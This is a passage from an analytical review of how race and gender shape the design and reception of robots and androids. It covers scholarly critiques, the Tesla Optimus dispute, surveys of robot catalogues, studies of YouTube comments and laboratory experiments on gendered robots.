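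Cave and Dihal can explain a white robot servant as a replacement for servants of colour, whereas Sparrow expects a servile role to make a robot seem Black or Brown. Their account is flexible, perhaps too flexible, because it explains powerful white machines by status and humble ones by erasure. It is hard to think of a white robot that would count against it. Many clever, powerful machines of other races would be a better test. Cave and Dihal mention *Westworld* and *Humans*, two recent television series whose androids have a mix of skin tones, as attempts to change the pattern.

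Quillette's *The White of the AI* (2021) rejects Cave and Dihal's whole approach, arguing that the essence of AI is the automation of mathematics and logic, not racism or colonialism. That may be a fair description of an algorithm, but Cave and Dihal are mostly writing about how people portray AI, and mathematics does not explain why the Terminator is white. Their paper is weaker on the consequences of these portrayals. They fear that white images of AI affect who gets hired to build it, and they speculate that people will trust a machine they see as white over a human who is not, but they test neither idea.

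Neda Atanasoski and Kalindi Vora, who work in feminist and race studies, are much less concerned with what a machine looks like. Their book *Surrogate Humanity* (2019) treats robots and other technologies as surrogates for the people who have done degraded work. They argue that the free individual of Western political thought has always depended on other people being enslaved, indentured or colonised. Promoters of automation promise to free everyone from drudgery, and even to leave racial difference behind. Atanasoski and Vora call this ideology "technoliberalism" and argue that it preserves the position of the servant and merely puts a machine in it.

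The machine also hides people who are still working, much as Chasin said of household electronics. Atanasoski and Vora's examples include Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small computer tasks for pay, and Alfred, a service whose workers run errands for subscribers. In an earlier article, also called *Surrogate Humanity*, they say that revealing these workers is not enough. They want to change the idea of the human that makes some people's work seem creative and other people's replaceable.

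On this view, Sparrow's blue robot would be no improvement, because it would still have a servant's role. Schnepf (2021), in *Disenchanting Technoliberalism*, admires the theory's breadth, which extends from military drones to sex robots and service apps. But that breadth makes it unclear what the theory would exclude. A dishwasher also takes over low-status work, yet it seems a stretch to say that owning one reinforces racial hierarchy. The theory's claims about hidden labour are easier to assess, because researchers can find out who does the work on a particular platform and what it pays.

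In *Race after Technology* (2019), the sociologist Ruha Benjamin describes the "New Jim Code", technology that reproduces discrimination while seeming more objective than the people it replaces. The name recalls the Jim Crow laws that enforced segregation in the American South. One of her examples is Beauty AI, an online contest in which a "robot jury" judged selfies by wrinkles, facial symmetry, skin colour and other features. More than 6,000 people from about 100 countries entered, and nearly all the winners were white. The jury was software, so the result had nothing to do with a robot's white shell or face.

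Cave and Dihal retell another of Benjamin's examples, about a man who had worked on speech recognition for Siri. While his team was adapting it to Australian, Singaporean and Indian English, he asked his boss about African American English. The boss answered that Apple products were "for the premium market". This is one former employee's recollection, but this kind of discrimination is relatively easy to measure. Researchers can test whether a robot understands Black speakers as well as white ones and whether its cameras detect dark faces as reliably as light ones.

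Sparrow considers biased data important but treats it as separate from the race people see in a robot. For example, a green robot that nobody thinks of as having a race could still fail to understand a Black customer. If engineers fixed that failure, Benjamin's complaint about the robot would be much weaker, but Atanasoski and Vora would still object to the idea of a perfect servant.

### The dispute over Tesla's Optimus

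In August 2021 Elon Musk announced that Tesla would build a humanoid robot, then called the Tesla Bot and later Optimus. According to Morris (2021), in *Elon Musk unveils Tesla robot, baffling analysts and thrilling the Internet*, it was supposed to take over dangerous, repetitive and boring work. Tesla had no robot to show. Input's *Elon Musk's Tesla Bot is just another empty promise* describes how a person in a white bodysuit, with a black hood and dark glass over the face, instead walked stiffly on stage and danced to electronic music.

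Davi Ottenheimer, who writes on digital ethics, saw Tesla's robot as a "petite black woman" standing next to her white male owner. In flyingpenguin's *Tesla's Black-Face Robot*, he points to its dark face, its wide hips, and Musk's talk of it bending down to pick things up and going out for groceries. Musk also said people could run away from the robot and probably overpower it, which Ottenheimer took as a fantasy of control. He compared the dance to a minstrel show, a form of American entertainment in which mostly white performers blackened their faces to caricature Black people.

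Edward Jones-Imhotep, a historian of technology, made a similar comparison, telling WIRED that Tesla's presentation "obviously evokes minstrelsy and blackface" (republished by the University of Toronto, 2022). He studies "Black androids", mechanical figures built between the mid-eighteenth and late twentieth centuries as racist depictions of Black people. In his view, Tesla had brought back a late nineteenth-century version of these figures and presented it as progress.

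Other people saw Optimus differently. Joury (2021) writes in *Do Robots Have a Race?* that the robot brought to mind a light-skinned woman in a black headdress, and welcomes its mixed colours as a possible statement against religious bias. Sparrow told Scientific American that he thinks he reads Optimus as white. He suspects that Tesla avoided making it all white so that it could defend the design. The anthropologist Lionel Obadia suspects that critics see race in such robots because they are looking for it.

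Some of Ottenheimer's evidence is weak. Building a robot that people can outrun is sensible, whatever its colour. Tesla gave the robot's height as 5 feet 8 inches, about four inches taller than the average American woman, so "petite" is a poor description. When one man told Ottenheimer that the face had to be dark because it was a screen, Ottenheimer sent him black text on a white background and asked whether he could read it. That was a fair answer, though a company might still prefer dark glass for other reasons.

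Jones-Imhotep's comparison is more convincing because it concerns the performance. A person with a blacked-out head danced for an audience just before it heard about a tireless new worker, and Tesla could have foreseen how that would look. But it doesn't follow that the machine Tesla has since exhibited, which is mostly white with a black head and black panels, represents a Black person. Sparrow's own test is whether most people who encounter a robot respond to it as having a race, and we can't learn that from a few commentators who disagree with each other.

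### White plastic or white skin

Manufacturers have a simpler explanation for white robots. *Humans Show Racial Bias Towards Robots of Different Colors* (Ackerman, 2018) reports that several companies told IEEE Spectrum their social home robots were white because white goes best with other home decor. This is believable, since refrigerators and washing machines are often white too, and people do not think of them as belonging to a race. The roboticist Christoph Bartneck told Ackerman that engineers often get the working parts of a robot right first and treat the cover as an afterthought, which gives little reason to suspect a racial plan.

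Bartneck and Sparrow both reply that intentions do not settle whether a robot's colour has racial meaning. White might have such meaning on a machine with a face even if it has none on a washing machine. Sparrow also argues that whiteness was never really about skin colour, since white people's skin is not white. On this view, whiteness is a status people associate with purity and other virtues, so glossy plastic may convey it better than a realistic skin tone. Cave and Dihal add that racists have long described people of colour as dirty, so even the association between white and clean has a racial history.

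The problem with this reply is that it would apply equally well to objects that have no race, such as a bathtub. Sparrow also allows that people may see silver and gold robots as white, and a service robot of any other colour as Black or Brown. If all of these possibilities supported his argument, no robot's colour could be evidence against it. He avoids this by insisting that people's actual responses must determine a robot's race, and he accepts that some robots will have none.

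In the best-known experiment, Bartneck, Sparrow and their colleagues adapted a video game that measures racial bias in decisions to shoot, using photographs of Nao recoloured to match human skin. The results therefore provide little evidence about how people see Nao in its ordinary white plastic. Sparrow suggests asking people to describe ordinary robots of different colours and seeing whether they mention race unprompted. He also wants experimenters to check whether people respond in the same way to any object of a similar colour. If people reacted the same way to a brown box and a brown robot, they would probably be responding to the colour rather than to a race they saw in the robot.

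On present evidence, the white shells of robots probably reflect the influence of appliances and science fiction more than any wish to make robots look like white people. Some people could still see these robots as racially white, and this seems more likely the more humanlike the robot is. The appliance explanation doesn't apply to androids with realistic skin, because their makers have to choose a human skin tone.

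### Gender and race together

Android makers usually choose a gender and a skin tone together, and they have chosen from a narrow range. Cave and Dihal quote the roboticist Laurel Riek and the philosopher Don Howard, who wrote in 2014 that the vast majority of androids looked Asian or Caucasian "for no discernible reason". Bina48, one of the few exceptions, is a copy of a particular Black woman.

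Critics who study race alone can miss how much gender affects the way robots are portrayed. Park (2021) makes this objection to Cave and Dihal in *More than Skin Deep*, arguing that whiteness takes many forms and combines with gender and other categories. Cave and Dihal's own film examples support this argument. Arnold Schwarzenegger's Terminator is white, muscular and threatening, while Ava, the android in *Ex Machina*, is white, beautiful and deceptive. Ava's inventor also keeps Kyoko, a silent android who looks East Asian, and uses her for housework and sex.

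In their reply, *Race and AI*, Cave and Dihal argue that variety of this sort is not diversity, because white machines can play almost any part while machines of other races get a few stereotyped ones. Kyoko is a good example of a stereotyped part. She also belongs to a tradition that scholars call techno-Orientalism, which associates Asian people with advanced technology and makes them seem less than human. In *Asiandroid*, Fernandez (2023) traces this tradition through the history of androids and robots in science fiction.

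Race also complicates the feminist comparison between household devices and wives. In many homes a paid maid, often a woman of colour, did the housework, and in slave-owning households an enslaved woman did. In *Why the Sex Robot Becomes the Killer Robot*, Atanasoski and Vora recall that Black feminists such as Angela Davis criticised theories of housework that overlooked enslaved women. The literary scholar Jennifer Rhee, whom Cave and Dihal cite, similarly argues that advertisements for household robots promise white women freedom from chores but leave out the women of colour who do those chores now, in their own homes and in other people's. A critic who looked only at gender might see such advertisements as progress.

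Most of this work interprets films, advertisements or individual robots, and very little of it measures how people respond to gender and race together. When Sparrow wrote, he could cite only three studies in which people attributed a race or ethnicity to robots. In one of them, Strait and colleagues compared public comments on Black, white and East Asian androids, but all three looked female, so the study could not show whether people would treat male androids differently. The theory also draws heavily on American history. Pepper and Nao came from companies in Japan and France, and an account based on slavery in the United States may not explain what a white shell means to a customer in Tokyo.

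## Counts of existing robots and public reactions to them

The critics' chosen examples can't show how common female robots are, but a count of existing robots can. One count covers all 251 robots in the ABOT database, the same database in which Sparrow counted white shells. Few of these robots look at all feminine, which is evidence against the view that designers usually make robots look like women.

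### The ABOT survey

Perugia, Guidi and colleagues (2022), in *The Shape of Our Bias*, asked 153 people to judge photographs of the robots online. According to ROBO-GAP, the team's website for the data, they divided the robots at random into five groups. Each person judged 50 or 51 robots, and at least 25 people judged each robot. Participants estimated a robot's age on a scale from 0 to 100 and rated how feminine, masculine and gender neutral it looked on three separate seven-point scales. Unlike a single scale from male to female, separate scales can distinguish a robot that seems both masculine and feminine from one that seems neither.

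The vast majority of the robots scored as masculine or neutral. Erica, an android from Ishiguro's laboratory with long hair and red lips, received one of the highest femininity scores. Topio, a table-tennis robot 1.88 metres tall with moulded plastic stomach muscles, was near the other extreme. The neutral robots, such as Jibo, a small robot that sits on a kitchen counter, tended to look less human.

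*How feminist do robots need to be?* (Eindhoven University of Technology, 2022) found no androgynous robots, meaning robots that score high on both masculinity and femininity. The researchers could not tell whether designers never build such robots or whether people find it hard to see both genders in one machine. If people do find it hard, they could still classify a robot designed to be androgynous as a man or a woman.

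Most of the robots looked like young adults. In *Not all sizes matter*, Guidi, Bracci and colleagues (2024) count only 12 with a perceived age of 14 or under. The Eindhoven notice suggests that designers avoid childlike robots because they want their machines to seem competent and precise.

Perugia and colleagues also compared the ratings with ABOT's records of each robot's physical features. Robots with features such as legs and a torso tended to look masculine, while those with eyelashes and clothes tended to look feminine. People apparently associated men with bodies that can act and women with decoration. This resembles an old feminist complaint that people treat the man as the standard human and the woman as a variation on him. But the comparison can't show that legs make a robot look masculine, because robots with legs may also be taller or have broader shoulders.

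A similar group of people would probably give the robots much the same average ratings. The reliability of these averages ranged from 0.896 for neutrality to 0.954 for femininity, where 1 is perfect. However, each average combines ratings from about 30 people. For one person's ratings, the standard formula gives an estimated reliability of only about 0.4 for femininity and 0.2 for neutrality. Individuals therefore disagreed a good deal, and some may well have seen a robot as male even though the data label it neutral. Men also gave the robots higher femininity ratings than women did, so the number of robots counted as feminine depends partly on who rates them.

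All the participants were Italian, and the team has invited researchers in other countries to repeat the survey. In *(Hu)man-Like Robots*, Roesler, Heuring and Onnasch (2023) provide some support from elsewhere. They showed 15 of the ABOT robots to 41 German speakers and 41 English speakers. Participants saw the more humanlike robots as more male, and the two language groups did not differ significantly. The study left out robots with obvious signs of gender, such as makeup, and the most humanlike robots, so its result does not apply to androids.

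### Whether the count undermines the feminist case

The survey refutes the claim that most humanoid robots look female, at least for the robots in the catalogue in 2022. Ferrer's study of news pictures also found far more masculine robots than feminine ones. But the feminist argument does not depend on most robots being female. Its first premise is that designers match a robot's gender to its job, which they could do consistently even if they built ten male robots for every female one.

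The published ROBO-GAP results do not show whether service robots differ from the rest, because the data contain only perceived age and gender, not what each robot is for. Someone could test this by looking up the intended job of all 251 robots and checking whether the receptionists and carers look more feminine than the guards and warehouse workers. This would not take much work, and it would be more informative than further examples of robot maids.

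Feminine robots seem to be more common among androids. Strait and colleagues' study of YouTube comments, described below, used videos of 12 androids, and the reported averages imply that six were female. The study included only androids whose videos had attracted at least 50 comments, which may have favoured female ones if those get more attention. Even so, half is a much larger share than feminine robots have in ABOT as a whole. Gender is plausibly more visible in androids, since a designer who adds skin, hair and a realistic face can hardly avoid suggesting a man or a woman.

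A plainer robot may be easier to see as gender-neutral. Perugia and Lisy discuss the technology scholar Roger Søraa's argument that humanoid robots cannot be "genderless", because everyone's ideas about human beings already include gender. The many neutral ratings in the ABOT survey count against a strong version of this view, but they don't refute it, because a robot that looks neutral in a photograph may seem male or female once it speaks.

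The survey's most serious limitation as a test of the feminist case is probably that ABOT's photographs convey no voice, the gender cue experimenters use most. The photographs also lack names, and the database does not cover assistants such as Siri and Alexa, which have no humanlike body and are the critics' best examples of feminine machines in ordinary homes.

A catalogue also gives a single laboratory prototype the same weight as a popular product. SoftBank built about 27,000 Peppers, whereas many androids exist in only one or two copies. The gender mix of the robots people meet could therefore be quite different from the mix in ABOT.

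Perugia and colleagues regard the shortage of feminine robots as a bias that designers need to correct. Correcting it would mean building more female robots, which is hard to reconcile with the criticism that such robots present women as servants. Sparrow's dilemma about race has the same structure. Feminists could escape the difficulty by asking for female robots in roles with authority, such as surgeon or engineer, or by asking for fewer robots of any gender. We can't determine which would be better for women just by counting female robots.

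### Sophia and the androids of 2025 and 2026

The best-known female android of the past decade is Sophia, which the Hong Kong company Hanson Robotics switched on in 2016. The company's founder, David Hanson, modelled the face partly on Audrey Hepburn and partly on his wife. Sophia usually appears without hair, with machinery visible through the back of its head, yet the face, makeup and name are enough for people to call it "she". Hanson said he intended Sophia as a companion for old people in care homes and a helper at large public events. He has long argued that people connect more easily with a machine that has an expressive human face, but this does not explain why the face should be a beautiful woman's.

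In October 2017 Saudi Arabia announced that it had made the robot Sophia a citizen. Critics pointed out that Saudi women still needed a male guardian's permission to travel abroad, while a machine that looked like a woman had appeared on stage in Riyadh without a guardian or a headscarf. The announcement was a publicity exercise and left Saudi women no worse off. It illustrates the objection that a female robot can be insulting because of what it expresses, regardless of its effects.

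Companies have recently begun to sell, or promise to sell, lifelike robots in both sexes. The Chinese carmaker XPeng presented a new version of its humanoid IRON in November 2025. The robot on stage had breasts and a narrow waist, and it walked so naturally that some viewers suspected a person was inside, so the company cut open the covering on its leg to show the machinery. XPeng's chief executive, He Xiaopeng, said that buyers would be able to choose a robot's sex, hair length and clothes, much as they choose the colour of a car. That explains why a female version exists but not why XPeng chose it for the launch, though a robot with an eye-catching female figure was likely to get more publicity than a plain one.

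UBTech, another Chinese company, followed in June 2026 with the U1, which comes in male and female versions. Some sellers advertise such robots as devoted. *Chinese firm sells hyper-real, 'always loyal' humanoid robots* (2026), an AFP report in Digital Journal, quotes the promise that the robot "will never betray you, will always be loyal to you". Strengers's complaint about femininity that exists to please others closely fits a loyal female android but not a loyal male one, although Atanasoski and Vora would object to both.

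Realbotix, an American company that grew out of a maker of sex dolls, began taking orders for four tabletop robots in November 2026. Their names, Aria, Mila, Dave and Amar, suggest two women and two men. The robots are essentially armless torsos. According to Thompson's *Americans can now order a US-made tabletop humanoid for under $12,000* (2026), the company built only the top half to keep the price down. Buyers also need a subscription for the robot to converse. According to MATR's *US-Made Tabletop Humanoid Robots Now Available for Pre-Order for under $12,000* (2026), Realbotix wants to relieve loneliness and will ship a limited number in 2027.

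The Realbotix machines have no arms and can't do laundry, and Koetsier (2026), in *Robots*, presents them as friends instead of servants. That would answer some of the criticism of robot maids. But a friend can disagree or stop visiting, and a company that sells friendship by subscription has little reason to build a robot that does either. Bhardwaj's worry about partners who never really refuse could also apply to a companion that only talks.

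Offering both male and female models moves part of the decision from the designer to the buyer, as Robertson found with the childcare robot PaPeRo. If most buyers choose the female model, most of these robots in homes will be female, even if the catalogue lists as many male models. Sales figures by sex would therefore be more useful than a list of models. Buyers also still choose only between male and female, so these products do not address the absence of androgynous robots in the ABOT survey.

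These few well-publicised cases can't establish a trend. Other companies have built machines for physical work that don't look like men or women. Tesla's Optimus, for example, has no face, hair or skin. It is reasonable to guess that companies make companion robots look like men and women but mostly don't do so with robots sold for labour. If so, feminist critics should expect the problem to be worst among companion robots.

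### Sexual comments about female androids

Unlike a catalogue, YouTube comments give some idea of how people respond to a robot, because people write them without a researcher asking about gender or race. *The Public's Perception of Humanlike Robots* (Strait, Aguillon and colleagues, 2017) originally used them to study the "uncanny valley", the unease many people feel at a figure that is almost but not quite human.

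They searched YouTube for 40 robots and noted the most-viewed video of each, skipping any that was explicitly negative. They kept 12 videos of androids and 12 of more mechanical robots, including Pepper and Honda's Asimo. From each video they took the top 50 comments in English, leaving out replies, for a total of 1,200. After the team discarded irrelevant comments, three assistants who did not know the hypotheses coded the rest. The assistants recorded whether each comment was positive or negative, whether it mentioned creepiness, and whether it expressed a fear that robots would take people's jobs or take over the world. Early in the coding, the team noticed so many sexual remarks that they added a category for objectification, which included explicit references to sex with the robot.

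On average, 44 per cent of the comments on a female android were objectifying, compared with 4 per cent for a male one. Among the mechanical robots, the figures were 9 per cent for female ones and 4 per cent for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. By comparison, 22 per cent of comments on androids mentioned creepiness or something similar. Several of the paper's test statistics do not match its averages, but recalculating them still shows a clear difference between female and male androids.

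Because the team added the category after seeing some of the comments, the finding was exploratory and needed repeating. *Uncanny, Sexy, and Threatening Robots*, a later study of comments on robot videos, took the robots' gender into account from the start and reports results mostly in line with the earlier work. It recommends moderately humanlike designs because people associate them with fewer negative attitudes.

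The male and female androids differed in more than gender, which weakens the conclusion that femaleness alone provokes sexual comments. Several of the female androids resembled attractive young women, including HRP-4C, whose exaggerated figure Robertson criticised. The male ones included doubles of Ishiguro and a Danish professor, a portrait of the novelist Philip K. Dick and a robot child. Commenters might have made fewer sexual remarks about a female android that looked like a middle-aged professor, and more about a male one that looked like a film star. These differences do little to excuse the designers, since they chose to make those female androids young and attractive.

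The comments also come from a small and unusual part of the audience. The video of Nadine, an android modelled on a professor in Singapore, had about 302,000 views and 293 comments, or roughly one comment per thousand views. YouTube's ranking then favours comments that other users like, which may include crude jokes. Strait and colleagues did not know who the commenters were but suspected that most were white men. The 44 per cent figure therefore describes the comments a visitor would find near the top of the page, not the share of people who think of a female android sexually when they see one.

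### Comments on Black, Asian and white androids

In *Robots Racialized in the Likeness of Marginalized Social Identities are Subject to Greater Dehumanization* (2018), Strait, Sánchez Ramos and colleagues extended the method to race. They compared YouTube comments on videos of three female androids: Bina48, which looks Black, Yangyang, which looks Asian, and Nadine, which looks white. They collected 535 comments and analysed the 328 left after removing duplicates, irrelevant remarks and comments in other languages. To check how YouTube users talk about women in general, they did the same for videos of three celebrities.

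Six assistants who did not know the hypotheses coded each comment for tone and for whether it was dehumanising. A comment counted as dehumanising if it was sexually objectifying or otherwise sexist, used a racial stereotype, or expressed verbal hostility or physical violence. The team acknowledged that, strictly speaking, nobody can dehumanise a machine, but reasoned that people readily treat androids as human and can then stop doing so.

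| Subject of the video | Appears as | Comments analysed | Dehumanising comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bina48 (android) | Black | 90 | 42% |
| Yangyang (android) | Asian | 76 | 36% |
| Nadine (android) | White | 162 | 18% |
| Beyoncé Knowles | Black | 181 | 11% |
| Liu Wen | Asian | 46 | 17% |
| Cameron Diaz | White | 122 | 13% |

People dehumanised Bina48 and Yangyang, the Black and Asian androids, about twice as often as Nadine, the white one. Comments on Bina48 were also more negative than those on Nadine, while comments on Yangyang and Nadine were about equally negative. The team attributed the mixed result for Yangyang to comments that were both friendly and dehumanising, such as one that called the robot cool and then asked whether people could have sex with it.

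The comments about Bina48 and Nadine differ greatly, but race is only one possible reason. The study used a single android for each race, so any other difference between the machines could have produced the same result. Bina48 is an older robot and consists only of a head and shoulders, so some of the hostility may have been a reaction to an eerie machine. The videos also showed the androids doing different things. The team could hardly have included a second Black android, because they knew of none. The narrow range of androids that critics complain about also makes it hard to test whether people respond to them with racial prejudice.

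The figure of 42 per cent for Bina48 does not show how many people said anything about race, because the coding combined sexual, racist and violent comments in one category. If most of the extra comments were insults about the robot's looks, the result would support a weaker conclusion than if they were racial slurs.

The results for the celebrities also make the racial explanation less certain. Beyoncé, the Black woman, received the lowest rate of dehumanising comments, although the three women's rates differ little and Liu Wen's is based on only about eight comments. If prejudice among YouTube users explained the results for the androids, one might expect some sign of it here too. Strait and colleagues suggest that racial biases are stronger towards robots, perhaps because people feel freer to insult a machine. But Beyoncé's fans are likely to watch a video of her, and their admiration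 could hide a prejudice that other viewers would express. The team accepted this limitation and called for a comparison with women who are not famous.

The 2017 and 2018 studies are not entirely independent, because both used the same three android videos and probably include some of the same comments. Together, they provide less evidence than two studies of different robots would.

Both studies show that some people, unprompted, write about female androids in sexual and degrading terms. Such comments are useful evidence because people in a laboratory may hide these thoughts from the experimenter. Abuse also occurs where people aren't anonymous. The 2018 paper cites a study in which more than 38 per cent of adolescents were abusive towards a female-looking virtual assistant in a supervised classroom.

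These findings do not show whether women are harmed. Strait and colleagues worry that people who get used to degrading humanlike robots may treat other people worse, but they did not follow the commenters over time. Someone who writes a crude joke about an android may already talk about women that way, so the robot may not have caused the attitude. Women who read the comments could still find them unpleasant or threatening, but neither study measured their reactions.

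People also attack robots that do not look like women. The 2018 paper describes passers-by kicking, punching and slapping a service robot, and children in a shopping mall being violent towards Robovie, a plain mechanical humanoid. Some of the hostility towards androids would probably remain even if designers removed every sign of gender and race.

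## Laboratory experiments on robot gender

Unlike the YouTube studies, an experiment can isolate the effect of gender by comparing two versions of one robot that differ only in their gender cues. HRI researchers have published dozens of such experiments since 2005. Most test whether people stereotype gendered robots, or whether people accept a robot more readily when its gender fits its job.

### A change of hair and lips

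The best-known experiment used Flobi, a robot head with exchangeable hair and lips. Friederike Eyssel and Frank Hegel of Bielefeld University in Germany published it in 2012 as *(S)he's Got the Look*. According to Pacific Standard's *Sex Stereotypes and the Single Robot*, they asked 60 students, half of them women, to evaluate "modern technologies of the future" from pictures. The heads were identical except that the feminine one had longer hair and slightly curved lips, while the masculine one had shorter hair and straight lips.

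The students rated how well 24 traits described the robot. Twelve were traits of agency, such as "assertive" and "dominant", and twelve were traits of communion, such as "polite" and "affectionate". The students also rated how likely they would be to use the robot for various jobs. According to Motherboard's *We're sexist toward robots*, the researchers had tested these jobs beforehand to make sure people associated them with men or with women. The male jobs included transporting things, repairing equipment and guarding a house, and the female ones included childcare, care of the elderly and tutoring.

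Students saw the short-haired robot as more agentic and the long-haired one as more communal. They also preferred the short-haired robot for the male jobs and the long-haired one for the female jobs. This is hard to explain without stereotypes, because a robot's hair has no bearing on whether it can repair a washing machine. Eyssel said the results showed "how deeply ingrained gender stereotypes seem to be".

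However, the picture gave students little besides gender to help them judge whether an unfamiliar robot head was "affectionate," and some may have guessed what the researchers were looking for. People who know what a robot can do might pay less attention to gendered features such as its hair. Dufour and Ehrwein Nihan's *Do Robots Need to Be Stereotyped?* (2016) considers whether a robot's technical characteristics could change how strongly people stereotype it.

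Later experiments reproduced only part of the result. Perugia and Lisy describe two experiments, with 83 and 107 participants, in which Jasmin Bernotat and colleagues, including Eyssel, showed people drawings of a robot whose waist and shoulders were varied to make it look male or female. Participants again thought the female version better suited to female jobs. They also rated it as more communal, though only marginally in the first experiment. But they did not find the male version more agentic or better suited to male jobs, and they had more confidence in the female version's abilities, which the researchers had not expected. In an experiment with Furhat, a robot with a projected face, the robot's gender by contrast affected its perceived agency but not its perceived communion.

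People seem to stereotype robots by gender, but the stereotypes differ between experiments. Stereotyping also depends on the observer. In Bernotat's second experiment, how much people stereotyped the robot was related to their benevolent sexism, the flattering but patronising belief that women need men's protection.

### Matching a robot's gender to its job

In *When stereotypes meet robots*, Tay, Jung and Park (2014) tested whether people prefer a robot that fits the stereotype of its job. The 164 participants met a physical robot that acted as either a healthcare assistant or a security guard. The healthcare robot's tasks included taking people's temperature, while the security robot asked for help with an intrusion into the research area. The researchers named the robot John or Joan, gave it a matching voice, and used nonverbal behaviour to make it seem extroverted or introverted.

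Participants preferred a female robot for healthcare and a male one for security. They also preferred an extroverted robot for healthcare and an introverted one for security. The team had checked that these stereotypes existed before testing them. Tay's thesis, *Understanding the effect of role gender and personality stereotypes on user acceptance*, describes these earlier stages of the project, in which 50 people sorted cards to show how they thought about social robots and 198 answered a survey about the gender and personality they expected in different roles. In a smaller experiment with 40 people in Singapore, Chee Tay and colleagues had also found that participants considered a security robot more useful and acceptable when its gender matched the job.

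These two experiments are some of the best evidence that matching works, because people dealt with a real robot doing a recognisable job. But both come from the same group, and researchers elsewhere have often found no such preference. In 2020 De'Aira Bryant, Jason Borenstein and Ayanna Howard showed 150 people videos of Pepper as a male robot called James, a female one called Mary or a gender-neutral one. The robot's gender did not significantly affect how far people trusted it to be competent in various occupations. Other experiments on trust have produced conflicting results. In one set of video stories, participants trusted the female robot less, whereas Bernotat's participants trusted the female robot more.

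In *Cobbler Stick With Your Reads*, Neuteboom and de Graaf (2021) tested gender and task together in an online experiment with 89 people recruited through social media. Each person saw a picture of Pepper, either with a blue tie and the name Alexander or with a pink scarf and the name Alexandra. They also read a short text in which the robot worked in a hospital, where it either analysed medical data to suggest treatments or recognised patients' feelings and offered emotional support.

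Participants trusted the robot's abilities more and thought it more competent when it analysed data. The robot's gender had no significant effect on trust, warmth or competence, and the emotional job did not suit Alexandra any better than Alexander. Contrary to the stereotype, participants rated Alexandra slightly less warm than Alexander in both jobs, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

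Neuteboom and de Graaf also report a possible tendency to dehumanise female robots. On a seven-point scale of "human uniqueness", meaning qualities such as higher reasoning that supposedly separate people from animals, the male robot averaged about 4.2 and the female one about 3.8. If the robot's gender made no difference, a gap this large would still occur about one time in ten. The paper reports 18 such tests, so one or two results this strong would be likely by chance alone. The evidence was somewhat stronger that robots seemed more like emotionless objects when their job clashed with their gender, but this result also fell just short of statistical significance. Given the YouTube studies, the idea that people dehumanise female robots deserves a larger test, but this experiment gives it little support.

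In two other experiments, people did a task together with Nao. Dieta Kuchenbrandt and colleagues had 73 people sort items into a toolbox or a sewing box under the instructions of a robot called Nero or Nera. Later papers describe the result differently. According to *Gender role stereotypes at work in humanoid robots* (Parlangeli, Palmitesta and colleagues, 2022), people made fewer mistakes with the toolbox regardless of the robot's gender. Neuteboom and de Graaf cite it as evidence that people make more mistakes when the robot's gender and the task clash. In the other experiment, with 120 people, Natalia Reich-Stiebert and Eyssel found that participants who did a stereotypically male task with a female robot were more willing to meet the robot again than those whose robot matched the task.

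Matching a robot's gender to its job therefore seems to help only in some situations, so a company cannot safely assume that it will help with a new robot.

### What companies gain from gendering a robot

A list of only successful experiments can make a robot's gender seem to have a strong and reliable influence. *Gender and Robots* (2022), a literature review, gives this impression when it describes the effects as "consistent". Its examples include people who spoke more quietly to a female robot, even when the robot itself spoke louder, and children who preferred to play with robots of their own gender.

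Perugia and Lisy searched five databases and included experiments whether or not they had found an effect. The 35 papers in their review measured 132 outcomes. The robot's gender by itself significantly affected 22 of these outcomes, or 17 per cent. At the usual threshold for significance, about seven significant results would have appeared by chance, so gender probably has some effects, but it usually made no detectable difference.

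The effects appeared mainly on measures of stereotyping, such as ratings of communion and suitability for male or female jobs. There were no effects on the 15 measures of how much people liked the robot, the eight measures of acceptance or the ten measures of competence.

This weakens the commercial case for gendered robots. A company that gives its robot a woman's voice presumably expects customers to like the robot more or be more willing to use it. If the voice only makes customers think the robot is suited to looking after children, the company has reinforced a stereotype and gained little. Perugia and Lisy conclude that a robot's gender seems "more harmful than useful as a design feature".

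The review counted significant results, though, and many of the experiments were too small to detect a modest effect. Half had fewer than about 80 participants. With 40 people judging each version of a robot, an experiment has a good chance of detecting a difference only if it is fairly large, around 0.6 standard deviations. A company might value a much smaller advantage. Still, if gender made robots considerably more likeable, at least a few of the 23 measures of liking and acceptance should have shown it.

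An overall average can also hide the benefits of matching a robot's gender to its job. If people rated a female nursing robot one point higher than a male one, and a male security robot one point higher than a female one, male and female robots would have equal averages across the two jobs, even though a company could gain by matching. Tay and colleagues found this kind of pattern. The lack of an overall effect on acceptance is therefore good evidence against making robots female in general, but much weaker evidence against matching.

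Service robots may be an exception. Perugia and Lisy later added five papers from 2021 and 2022, three of them about services. In one, people reported more pleasure and satisfaction with a female service robot than with a male one. In another, people were more willing to use a cooperative female robot than a competitive male one, although robots did no better overall when their personality fitted their gender. In the third, customers felt more comfortable and in control with a robot of their own gender, but thought no better of the brand.

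Female robots have also raised more money. In one experiment, the robot Nexi described its hardware and skills to 134 people and then asked for a donation. Men in particular gave more when it had a female voice. In a smaller experiment with the robot Nao, people also donated more to the female version. Companies may reasonably care more about what customers pay than about how likeable customers say a robot is.

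The commercial case for gendering robots thus looks weak in general but stronger for robots that serve customers, where feminist critics think gendering does most harm. Perugia and Lisy suspect that people prefer female robots in these roles because they are used to seeing women do them. They argue that designers need not give in to a preference that comes from discrimination. A hotel chain might not be persuaded, but it would struggle to claim that the preference had nothing to do with stereotypes about women.

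### Are robots male by default?

Most experimenters compare two versions of one robot, so their results may not apply to other robots. Parlangeli and colleagues, at the University of Siena, instead chose eight quite different robots from the ABOT database. Earlier raters had seen four of them as masculine and four as feminine. The feminine ones included Posy, the flower-girl robot that Robertson criticised, and Nadine, the android from the YouTube studies.

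The team first asked 240 Italians whether a man or a woman should do each of eight jobs. The male jobs were mowing the lawn, shovelling snow, driving and being a bodyguard. The female ones were decorating the house, preparing meals, teaching and staying home with a sick child. Participants' stereotypes about people were fairly mild, averaging 2.6 for the male jobs and 3.15 for the female ones on a scale from 1 (always a man) to 5 (always a woman). Each person then saw pictures of one masculine and one feminine robot and rated how well each would do the same jobs.

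Participants found the masculine robots less suitable for jobs they considered more feminine. Each step towards "always a woman" lowered the masculine robots' ratings by about a third of a point on a five-point scale and raised the feminine robots' ratings by about a sixth of a point. This is useful evidence that people carry their stereotypes over from humans to robots, because the team measured job stereotypes and robot ratings in the same participants.

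Masculine robots seemed better suited to male jobs whether they looked like people or like machines, but feminine robots seemed better suited to female jobs only if they looked very human. Parlangeli and colleagues conclude that people see robots as male unless something clearly marks them as female. They compare this to markedness in linguistics, where one form of a word is the default and the other has an added marker, as with "actor" and "actress".

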